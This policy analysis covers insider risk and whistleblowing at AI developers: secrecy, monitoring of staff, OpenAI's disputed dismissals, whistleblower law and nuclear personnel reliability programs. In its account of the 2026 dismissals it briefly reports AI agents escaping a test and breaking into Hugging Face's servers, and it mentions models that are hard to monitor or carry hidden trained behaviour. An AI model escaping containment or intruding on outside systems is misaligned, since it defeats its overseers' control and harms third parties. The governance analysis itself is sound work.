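The Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Under the initiative, the department also prosecuted university researchers, often for failing to disclose links to Chinese institutions. Several of those cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. The next month, the department said the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias and ended it.

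*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, PNAS, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them. Yet 89 percent of the scientists surveyed said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

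The survey had no comparison group, and nobody had asked the same people these questions before 2018. Frightened scientists may also have been more likely to answer. Some of the fear could have come from the rise in anti-Asian violence during the pandemic, when the survey took place.

Also, not everyone who thinks about leaving does leave. But the research team used publication records to count actual moves, and found that more than 1,400 US-based scientists of Chinese descent switched to Chinese institutions in 2021, 22 percent more than the year before. Better funding in China and family reasons surely account for some of these moves.

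An AI developer cannot prosecute anyone, so its staff have less to fear from it than professors had from the Justice Department. They can also leave more easily. If an American company treats its Chinese-born researchers as likely spies and some return to China, they take everything they remember. A foreign competitor could then legally gain the knowledge the company was trying to protect.

### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

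The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known test of compartmentalisation. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, enforced strict compartments and believed that they also improved efficiency by keeping people's minds on their own work.

Many scientists disagreed. The physicist Leo Szilard complained after the war that the compartments had delayed the bomb, because people who held different parts of an answer could not put them together. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapon design laboratory at Los Alamos, persuaded Groves to allow a weekly meeting where senior staff could discuss the whole problem.

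The physicist Richard Feynman later described one cost of secrecy at Los Alamos. Young technicians there were running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and they had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, they began improving the methods themselves and working nights, and they finished nine problems in three months. The group had also found a way to run several problems at once, so motivation explains only part of the ninefold increase in speed.

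The other story is about safety at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee, which enriched uranium. Staff there did not know how little uranium could start a nuclear chain reaction when dissolved in water. A visiting physicist, Emilio Segrè, noticed that they were storing it dangerously. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the physics, which the Army had wanted to keep from the plant, and the plant's engineers redesigned the storage. An AI developer could create a similar danger if the people running a model did not know what another team's tests had shown about it.

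Both accounts are recollections told decades later by one man who was famous for his stories. They show how compartments can do harm, but not how much time the project lost overall.

#### The spies who got through

Compartments didn't stop Soviet spies either. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of it in 1945. Theodore Hall, a physicist who arrived at 18, passed on information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design.

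Fuchs and Hall did not have to break into another compartment, because they worked on the bomb's design themselves. George Koval's job was to check radiation levels, first at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, and it took him into many buildings that other staff could not enter. Security staff and system administrators at an AI company have similarly broad access.

The spies are weaker evidence against compartmentalisation than they first appear. Fuchs and Hall worked at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had won more openness than Groves wanted, so critics of secrecy have to explain why the worst leaks came from there. They could answer that Los Alamos had the most valuable secrets and would have attracted spies under any rules. David Greenglass, a machinist there, supplied only rough sketches of the parts he helped make, so limits on his knowledge may have reduced the damage he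 did.

### What AI company staff report

Accounts from AI companies are few and anecdotal. Several people described OpenAI's restrictions to the Financial Times in July 2025. While the company was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to it. One person said the rules became very tight and people had access to either everything or nothing. The company later began giving people access to the specific parts they needed, which suggests the original rules had interfered with work.

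Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, published a mostly admiring essay about the company. He called OpenAI very secretive and wrote that he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on. He also wrote that he learned some company news from the press before OpenAI announced it internally. Secrecy inconveniences staff in that position, and they see little benefit from it. His essay does not give secrecy as his reason for leaving.

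Current and former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company had made it harder to release papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. One former researcher called being unable to publish a career killer. Scientists build their reputations on papers, so these restrictions may harm them more than having their file transfers logged. However, the six-month rule exists mainly to keep an advantage over competitors, and would probably remain even if DeepMind did not fear spies.

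Researchers have left every large AI developer in recent years, but those who gave public reasons mostly cited safety, pay, or the direction of the company. No published data show how many left because of monitoring or restricted access. Staff who resent these controls may take a better offer without saying why they left, so the lack of news reports about such departures is weak evidence that they don't happen.

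Anthropic has come closest to measuring the cost in research time, with its test environments for network isolation. It has not published the results.

### When the costs may be worth paying

Much of the secrecy at these companies would exist without an insider risk program. Trade secrets, unreleased products and confidentiality agreements are normal in the technology industry, and people who join a frontier developer know this. To isolate the effect of strict monitoring, a survey would therefore need to compare secretive companies that have it with secretive companies that don't, and none of the surveys does this.

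Staff may also accept restrictions when they understand what is at stake. According to AsiaOne, the OpenAI employees who complained about security wanted tighter controls because they thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. Many Manhattan Project scientists put up with censored mail and fenced towns because they feared a German bomb. Both groups are unusual, however, because the OpenAI employees had chosen to complain and the scientists were working during a war. People who support security in general may still object when it blocks their own project.

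Theft and sabotage harm honest employees too. When the system administrator described earlier deleted a defence manufacturer's software, about 80 of his former colleagues lost their jobs. An incident can also lead to harsher rules than the company would have chosen calmly. Los Alamos got its polygraphs and FBI interviews during a scandal, which is an argument for introducing moderate controls before one happens.

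But departures can spread research secrets as effectively as theft. If unpopular controls at the invented AI developer with 6,000 employees raised the share leaving each year from 10 percent to 11 percent, another 60 people would go. If a quarter of those joined competitors, 15 more people a year would take what they remembered with them. They would know less than a thief with a full copy of the code, and most would honor their confidentiality agreements. Still, a company that counts only the thefts it prevented would overlook what it lost through these departures.

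The trade-off between security and disruption to staff depends on the control. Putting model weights behind a restrictive interface affects few people's daily work, but hiding every team's research from every other team affects almost everyone's.

### Positive deterrence

CERT, the Carnegie Mellon group, has proposed reducing insider risk through positive deterrence, which tries to give staff fewer reasons to harm their employer rather than making them afraid of being caught, as ordinary deterrence does. Staff might even welcome this approach. A CERT team led by Andrew Moore set out the idea in 2016 in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, and the group's handbook now recommends it.

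The team focused on whether people are absorbed in their work, feel connected to their colleagues, and believe that the organisation values them and treats them fairly. Psychologists call this last belief perceived organisational support. A company can improve it by explaining promotion decisions, settling complaints quickly and helping employees through a crisis. CERT says the company would still need monitoring and access controls alongside these measures.

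Direct evidence is limited. Moore's team surveyed insider risk practitioners at roughly two dozen organisations and found that those with more supportive management reported less insider misbehaviour. With so few organisations, one or two unusual ones could change the result. The same people judged both the management and the misbehaviour, and a recent theft may itself make an employer less supportive.

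Research on ordinary workplaces gives the idea more support. In 1990 the psychologist Jerald Greenberg published a study of three factories owned by one manufacturer, which had temporarily cut pay by 15 percent at two of them. At one of the two, a senior executive explained the reasons at length and expressed regret, while staff at the other got a short announcement. Theft rose at both, but much more where staff got the short announcement, and it fell again when normal pay returned. The study covered only three factories, and what staff stole was tools and supplies, but it measured theft over time instead of asking people about it. The fairness result from Thiel and colleagues is consistent with Greenberg's findings.

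Support from managers should help most against sabotage. It is less promising against theft, where CERT found grievances much less often. A happy engineer can still want a copy of her own code, and a manager's support will not dissuade a spy who joined in order to steal.

It might do more for an employee under pressure from a foreign state. Someone whose parents the police have visited can comply, resign, or tell the company. He is more likely to tell the company if he expects help and does not expect to lose his access or his career for asking, though nobody has tested this.

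## When is a leak whistleblowing?

Monitoring software can flag whistleblowers as well as spies, so a company needs another way to tell them apart. Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. A protected disclosure is whistleblowing that the law shields from retaliation, a much smaller category. A company can therefore legally fire an employee for leaking even if the employee warned the right person about a real danger.

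### What, to whom and how

It helps to ask what the employee disclosed, to whom, and how they took or sent it. American courts consider similar questions when an employee has copied an employer's documents to support a complaint. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeals court listed six factors, including how the employee obtained the documents, who received them, what they contained, and whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking the employer's privacy policy.

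Protection under whistleblower laws usually depends on whether the employee reasonably believed that the information showed a problem, not on why they disclosed it. An engineer with a grudge may still be reporting a real danger, and good intentions don't prevent a leak from causing a disaster.

A report to a regulator is the easiest case to classify as whistleblowing. Suppose an engineer learns that her company hid a serious safety incident, and she sends California's attorney general the two-page internal account of it. The account suggests a violation of law, the attorney general can investigate, and she sent only what she needed to report the incident. If she had copied the whole code repository to be safe, she would still be a whistleblower, but the company could fairly object to how much she took.

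When an employee gives a safety finding to an outside evaluator, whether it is a leak depends on what the company has authorised. Sending test results that the evaluator's contract covers is ordinary work. If her manager told her to withhold the results, the company would consider sending them a leak, though it may also be whistleblowing. The evaluator may understand the danger better than any regulator, but can't order the company to do anything and may have signed an agreement not to publish.

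A document given to a journalist is harder to judge because it often contains both a warning and a secret. On 1 September 2026, The Information published an article about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. The article alerted readers to a possible danger, but it may also have revealed something about an unpublished method to competitors. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI raised this problem in 2024 when he criticised the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked companies not to punish staff who publish confidential information after other channels fail. He called such disclosures potentially "outright dangerous" and said that staff could discuss risks without confidential material, according to remarks quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*. Staff often can, but managers can easily deny a warning that contains no details. A confidential report to a regulator avoids much of the problem, if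 there is a regulator with the power and expertise to act on it.

Publishing model weights on principle is not whistleblowing, even if the employee sincerely believes that no company should control such a powerful model alone. Publishing them doesn't show what the company did wrong, it gives the model to criminals and hostile states along with everyone else, and nobody can undo it. She can make her argument without releasing the weights. If she thinks they contain evidence, such as a hidden behaviour trained into the model, a regulator could have experts examine them on the company's own servers.

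### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how the company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

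OpenAI said that the three employees it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Information Age, *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data*, 2026). On 9 October it called this a "breach of trust" and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it has not said publicly what they were.

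Korbak, Wang and Balesni had given their side a day earlier, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that they acted within the company's working norms and that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny being the source of The Information's article, which they say undermined their own work. Otherwise, their accounts describe three quite different situations.

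Korbak says OpenAI told him in a meeting that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way.

Balesni was working on commitments between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. He says board members and senior executives knew of this work, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

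Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. The messages appeared in her own inbox without a label showing whose they were. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

If these accounts are right, Wang disclosed nothing to an outsider, so her case concerns access rather than leaking. OpenAI's records should show when she asked IT to remove the access and when she reported the email. Korbak was authorised to talk to METR, so the question is whether he told it more than OpenAI had agreed to share. Balesni's contacts apparently included people at other AI companies. Competitors could get a hint of what OpenAI was trying from a proposal about which model designs to avoid, even with the details removed.

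OpenAI's statements leave METR's role unclear. Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. But OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that some of it involved that work. METR declined to comment.

The company may have good evidence but be unable to publish it without exposing the secrets it is trying to protect. A safety researcher can also share too much information, and a company must be able to dismiss one who does. But neither side appears to have published evidence since 9 October that would settle what happened, and no independent reviewer is known to have examined the records.

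The claim that colleagues are afraid rests mainly on what those colleagues have told the three. Still, even if every dismissal was justified, the lack of detail is a practical problem. If nobody knows what Korbak did wrong, the next person who works with METR may withhold information that the rules allow METR to see. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators, and a research leader wrote in a memo that they "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which include clear rules for working with evaluators.

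### Aschenbrenner's dismissal and the exit agreements

OpenAI had dismissed staff for alleged leaking before. In April 2024, The Information reported that the company had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, but could not establish what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later gave his version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and thezvi summarises it.

Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against foreign spies. After a serious security incident, he shared it with the board, and HR gave him an official warning for sharing it. The company later went through his communications. It objected mainly to a planning document he had sent to outside researchers about six months earlier, after removing what he considered confidential. OpenAI pointed to a line about preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most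 kinds of work) in 2027 or 2028. He says the company told him it fired him, instead of warning him, because of the security memo.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with how he described its security.

The memo was not a leak, because a board oversees the company and needs to know about its weaknesses. The planning document went to outsiders, so sharing it could have broken a rule. Aschenbrenner says that sharing documents for feedback was normal at OpenAI, and if so, both sides could be partly right. Suppose a full search of employees' messages would find minor violations by 60% of them. A company that searched only its critics' messages could then find true grounds to dismiss 60% of those critics. To determine whether a dismissal is retaliation, a reviewer therefore needs to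 know why the search began and what happened to others who did the same thing.

OpenAI also restrained people who had disclosed nothing. Its exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, said the paperwork made clear that he would lose his vested equity, which he had already earned, within 60 days if he didn't sign. He refused, although the equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

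A non-disparagement agreement does little for security, because a confidentiality agreement already forbids former employees to reveal research secrets. The non-disparagement agreement adds a ban on remarks such as "the company is careless about safety", which reveal no secrets. After Vox reported on the papers in May 2024, OpenAI said that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers, and would release former employees from the clause unless it was mutual. Senator Grassley's office says that he wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later that year about confidentiality agreements that were allegedly restrictive enough to be illegal.

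Disputed dismissals have continued. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They point out that hardly anyone in her position can prove retaliation.

### What the law protects

Three sets of rules bear most directly on AI developers' staff, though the American federal bill is not yet law.

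| | California's SB 53 and general whistleblower law | EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents; all employees for violations of law | Employees, contractors, former staff and applicants | Employees and contractors, current and former |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger; violations of law | Violations of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Weak security; violations of federal law; failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
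| Outside recipients | Attorney general and federal authorities; other government agencies for violations of law | Competent authorities; the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| Private evaluator | Not a listed recipient | Only if it runs the company's reporting channel | Perhaps, if it works for the company and has authority to investigate |

#### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

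The new protection for reporting such a danger applies only to "covered employees," the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include some thefts of model weights that cause harm. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the definition of a covered employee could include anyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The protection excludes contractors and outside evaluators. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

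All employees have more protection when they report a violation of law, even if it isn't catastrophic. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, including by insiders, and to follow what they publish. So if a company claims that two people approve every access request but lets engineers approve their own, any employee can report that to the state.

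SB 53 protects a covered employee's reports to superiors and to covered colleagues with authority to investigate. The only outside recipients it covers are public authorities. METR's staff are none of these, even when the company has invited them in, so SB 53 does not protect an employee who tells them about a danger. If Korbak had reported the same danger to his manager, that report could have qualified for protection. A report to a federal agency that tests AI models probably could have too.

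The strongest part of the law is its burden of proof, set out in the text on FindLaw. Suppose a company fires an engineer two weeks after she reports a danger to the attorney general, saying she mishandled files. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the much stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her over the files anyway. A judge can also order temporary relief during the case, and must consider how the dismissal might frighten other staff.

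LawAI notes that California can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more than that fine.

#### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learn of through their work, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. That act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models adequately. An employee who reports that her company has failed to meet these requirements can therefore qualify for protection without showing that 50 people might die.

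She can go to a public authority without first telling her employer. She can go public if she has told an authority and it takes no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or immediately if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or that the authority would not deal with it. Giving a document to a journalist might qualify on those terms, whereas neither California's law nor the American bill lists journalists as recipients.

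Under the directive, a private evaluator such as METR isn't a public authority, and a confidential message to it isn't a public disclosure. But the directive lets a company have an outside organisation run its internal reporting channel. If the company gave METR that role, staff could report to METR with legal protection.

The directive is also clearer about how an employee may obtain evidence. It generally shields her from liability for getting the information unless doing so was itself a crime, such as hacking. Member states had to write these rules into national law, so they help an employee in Dublin or Paris much more than one in San Francisco.

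#### The American bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees who report any security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced AI system. A memo like Aschenbrenner's would be a good example of a protected report if a court accepted that the board had supervisory authority over him. An employee who won a retaliation case could get the job back, compensation and double back pay.

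The bill's list of recipients includes anyone "working for the employer" who the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate. An evaluator that a company hires to investigate an incident may fit this description, so Korbak's contacts with METR come closer to protection under this bill than under SB 53. But a court could decide that an independent non-profit does not work for the company, and an evaluator with no connection to the company would not qualify.

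The bill protects only "lawful" acts, so it would not help someone who broke into a colleague's account for evidence. It is less clear whether the bill would protect someone who copied a document in breach of company rules. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already shields people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover disclosures about dangers that break no law.

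AIWI, the whistleblower initiative, wants the bill to protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed. It also wants a ban on agreements that discourage reporting, because although staff cannot sign away their rights under the bill, a company could still ask them to sign an agreement that scares them out of reporting.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, but a 50 to 46 vote failed to bring the Senate's version to the floor, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). In September, negotiators seemed likely to work from the Senate committee's text and would then have to decide whether to add amendments that senators had not voted on. The whistleblower bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes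 it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions.

### How federal programs treated whistleblowers

The 2011 order required US government agencies to run insider threat programs but also protected whistleblowers, so agencies have since had to separate leaks from whistleblowing. A search for a leak can easily expose whistleblowers, as it did at the Food and Drug Administration in 2010. While looking for the source of a leak about medical devices, the agency installed monitoring software on the computers of scientists who had complained that it was approving unsafe devices. The software took screenshots and captured messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists.

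In June 2012, after the FDA case became public, the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, told agencies to make sure that monitoring did not interfere with confidential disclosures. The FDA's monitoring was not part of a program under the 2011 order.

That October, Obama issued a directive forbidding agencies to punish intelligence staff for reporting waste or wrongdoing through approved channels, including by revoking their security clearances. An employee who believed an agency had retaliated could eventually ask three inspectors general from outside the agency to review the case. Contractors such as Edward Snowden, who gave journalists a large collection of NSA documents in 2013, had no equivalent protection. Congress extended protection to intelligence contractors in 2018.

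The people running the programs did not always understand these rules. In 2014, Grassley told the Senate Judiciary Committee about a briefing at which the head of the FBI's insider threat program said that whistleblowers had nothing to fear because they had to register, though no such registration exists. The FBI officials left the briefing after about ten minutes.

Federal law requires government confidentiality agreements to state that they do not override whistleblower rights. An inspector general found that the NSA's agreements lacked this language (Wagner, 2026, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*). The omission persisted more than a decade after the requirement took effect, even though the agency had lawyers and inspectors general.

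No public figures show how often these programs have flagged lawful whistleblowers. The cases do show that written protection for whistleblowers is not enough, because someone also has to configure the software, train the investigators and check the forms.

### Most whistleblowers try inside first

Research on other industries suggests that most employees who report misconduct report it internally first, though companies sometimes fear that stronger whistleblower protection would send staff straight to regulators or the press. In a national survey of American employees, the Ethics Resource Center found that only 18 percent of those who reported misconduct went outside the company. Of that 18 percent, 84 percent had tried an internal report first, so only about 3 percent of all those who reported misconduct began outside.

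Whistleblowers who go to court also tend to raise their concerns internally first. For a 2010 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 people who had brought fraud cases against drug companies. Of the 22 who worked at the companies, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. The Securities and Exchange Commission reported in 2018 that about 83 percent of the employees who had received its whistleblower awards had raised their concerns internally or understood that their supervisors already knew.

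That last figure includes people who said nothing because they thought the company already knew, so it overstates how many reported internally. All three studies also rely on self-reports, and most of the misconduct they cover was ordinary fraud or rule-breaking rather than dangers that might be legal. But the few known AI cases fit the pattern. Aschenbrenner went to his board, and the OpenAI employees who worried about security went to senior leaders.

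If the pattern holds at AI developers, many disclosures to outsiders will come from people who first raised their concerns inside the company and were disappointed by the response. Stubben and Welch (2020) studied internal reporting at more than 1,000 American companies and found that those with more reports faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. The reports may not have prevented the lawsuits, since better-run companies may encourage more reporting, but the finding suggests that a company shouldn't treat a high number of internal reports as a sign of trouble.

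### Safeguards for dissent

Written rules for working with outsiders are the easiest safeguard to adopt, and the 2026 dispute shows why they are needed. For each evaluator, a company could list who may talk to it, what they may share without asking, and what needs approval and from whom. During an unusual investigation, a named person could answer questions within a day and record the answers. If Korbak had such a record, either he or OpenAI could now point to it.

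Rules can also be used to silence people. If staff need a manager's approval for every message to an evaluator, the manager can hold back bad news. The agreement with the evaluator should therefore let it interview staff privately on agreed subjects, without telling the company who said what. Staff should still protect details the evaluator doesn't need. For example, an evaluator can usually judge whether a safety test was sound without knowing how the model was trained.

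A protected reporting channel helps when an employee's concern is about their manager. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. But a covered employee who opens the reporting page on a company laptop may leave a trace in the security logs. The channel should work from a personal device, and an outside organisation should run it, because staff cannot check a company's promise to exclude the page from monitoring on its laptops.

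A reporting channel could accept only short written reports, so that thieves can't use it to send out files. An employee could give the title and location of the document that proves her claim and leave the document where it is. An authority with the necessary power could then demand it, and the company could preserve a copy that she can't alter and her manager can't delete. This is less useful if the recipient can't demand the document, or if the company deletes it before anyone asks for it.

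If colleagues guess who made the report anyway, her protection depends on who investigates her.

Independent investigators matter most when the complaint is about security. If an employee reports that the security team has ignored a weakness, that team should not search her messages for a leak. The team can supply the logs, but someone without a stake in the complaint should decide what to search for and how far back. Recording the reason before the search begins would also make it harder to look for any violation that might justify firing her. A small company may have nobody independent enough and would need an outside law firm, though a firm that wants more work from the company isn't fully independent either.

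An independent review before dismissal would address more of what went wrong in the OpenAI cases, if the former employees' accounts are accurate. A reviewer would see the confidential evidence, hear the employee's answer and check how the company had treated others who did the same thing. The company could suspend the employee's access during the review, so a real thief would gain little from the delay. If the hypothetical developer with 6,000 employees had ten such cases a year and each review took two weeks, it would pay for 20 weeks of leave, less than half of one employee's working year.

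Someone planning a theft could file a safety complaint first, hoping it makes them hard to fire. A review should therefore only delay a dismissal, with a fixed deadline. It could also help an honest company, because under SB 53 a developer may have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. An independent record made before the dismissal would be much more persuasive than an explanation written after the employee sues.

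The reviewer needs some power for the review to matter. If the chief executive chooses the reviewer, sets the questions and can ignore the answer, employees have little reason to trust the process. A board committee could appoint the reviewer for a fixed term and require executives to explain in writing any decision that goes against the findings. Employees with complaints about the board itself would still need a regulator.

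## What personnel reliability programs in other industries show

Personnel reliability programs certify people for sensitive posts and keep reassessing their fitness for them. The US military has run one for nuclear weapons work, called the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), since the early 1960s. Before anyone permanently loses a post under the PRP, an official has to explain the reasons in writing and a more senior official has to review them. RAND modelled part of SL4 on the PRP, so it matters how well the program has worked.

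### How the nuclear weapons program works

The program's manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), starts by identifying which posts need certification. Commanders must keep these posts to the minimum the work requires and review the list every year. Missile crew members hold critical posts because they have access to a weapon and know enough to damage or launch it. A crane operator who moves weapons but has no technical knowledge of them holds a controlled post. Cooks and clerks do not need certification, and neither do visitors if they stay with certified staff who could recognise an unauthorised act.

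To take a critical post repairing nuclear missiles, an Air Force technician needs a Top Secret clearance and has to take drug tests. Medical staff read her health records. Her certifying official, usually her commander, reads her personnel file, interviews her in person and decides whether she is reliable. The official has to pass similar screening before certifying anyone. If her background investigation is unfinished, the official can certify her provisionally, but she can't form a two-person team with another provisionally certified person.

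The evaluation continues as long as she holds the post. Her certifying official has to observe her often. She must report anything that might affect her own reliability or a colleague's, and she agrees to let officials look at her medical, police and credit records. Investigators repeat the background check every five years.

If someone with nuclear duties starts taking medicine that might impair their work, the certifying official can suspend them from those duties for up to three months, and can extend the suspension to a year. The official doesn't always learn the full reason for a suspension. For example, when a victim of sexual assault reports it confidentially, medical staff can have the victim suspended without revealing the assault.

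If the certifying official decides the technician no longer meets the standard, he has 15 working days to give her the reasons in writing. A reviewing official then examines the case and can ask for her side. If the reviewer agrees, the technician loses the post and the decision goes on her permanent record. Her superiors can later ask to reinstate her if the problem has gone away. Someone who lost certification because of an alcohol disorder, for instance, must complete treatment, follow an aftercare program for a year and get a favourable medical opinion.

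GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) notes that removal is not a punishment and is separate from any disciplinary action. But the protection against unfair removal is weaker than it looks, because a certifying official can decertify someone simply for having lost confidence in them, and the reviewing official is the person who certified that certifying official.

### How many people lose their certification

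*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) compiles the Defense Department's figures for 1975 to 1990. The table shows four of those 16 years.

| Year | People in the program | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

About 66,000 people lost their certification in those years. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of the cases and alcohol for about 10 percent. Most of the others involved criminal offences, negligence, a poor attitude, or physical, mental or character traits that made someone unreliable. Abrams attributes the falling rate mainly to drug tests and a strict drug policy that the military adopted in 1981.

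The program removed many people whose fitness was in doubt, but none of the categories is for spying or theft, so the figures don't show how well it found disloyal people. Officials removed 1,900 people during 1990, some of them for a poor attitude, and nobody knows how many others remained. This doesn't support Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time.

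The program is now much smaller. At the end of 2016 it covered 10,603 people, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017). Another 36,464 Air Force security staff were in a separate program with the same nine essential requirements, including US citizenship, a medical evaluation and constant monitoring by colleagues and superiors.

When the Air Force moved its guards to that separate program in early 2016, it reviewed 3,167 who had earlier failed or lost PRP certification. It found 2,628 of them, or 83 percent, eligible. Some had recovered from an injury or illness, so the original decisions weren't necessarily wrong. Still, the program had kept many people who could have done the work out of nuclear posts.

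The program required modest paperwork. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it covered 12,000 airmen in 2012 and took nearly 38,000 hours of administration at bases, or about three hours per person. The way units applied it caused larger problems. According to GAO, two official reviews in 2014 found that the program had become too complex and that units spent their effort preparing for inspections. Some units suspended people for a broken finger or an eye examination. Conscientious staff then put off needed treatment so they wouldn't let down their team, while others claimed to be stressed to escape unpleasant duties.

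### The Energy Department and civil nuclear plants

The Department of Energy has a similar program for staff who work with nuclear weapons and materials. Its *Human Reliability Program* (2004) merged two older programs, one for posts critical to national security and one for people who handle nuclear explosives. Participants go through a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review every year. They also take random drug and alcohol tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that looks after the warheads, held more than 80 percent of the program's posts in the late 2000s, according to its *Personnel Security Program*.

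ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) describes the military and civilian programs as closely related, but they differ in how someone who loses a post can challenge the decision. An Energy Department employee can request a hearing before an officer from outside the site's management, which gives more protection than a review by the next official up.

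Civil nuclear power plants are a closer comparison with AI developers because private companies run them and decide whom to let in. Before a worker may enter protected areas without an escort, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the company to confirm the person's identity and work history, check credit and criminal records, arrange a psychological assessment and test for drugs and alcohol. Supervisors and colleagues then watch for worrying behaviour. Foreign citizens can qualify for access, and workers who lose it can ask the company to review the decision.

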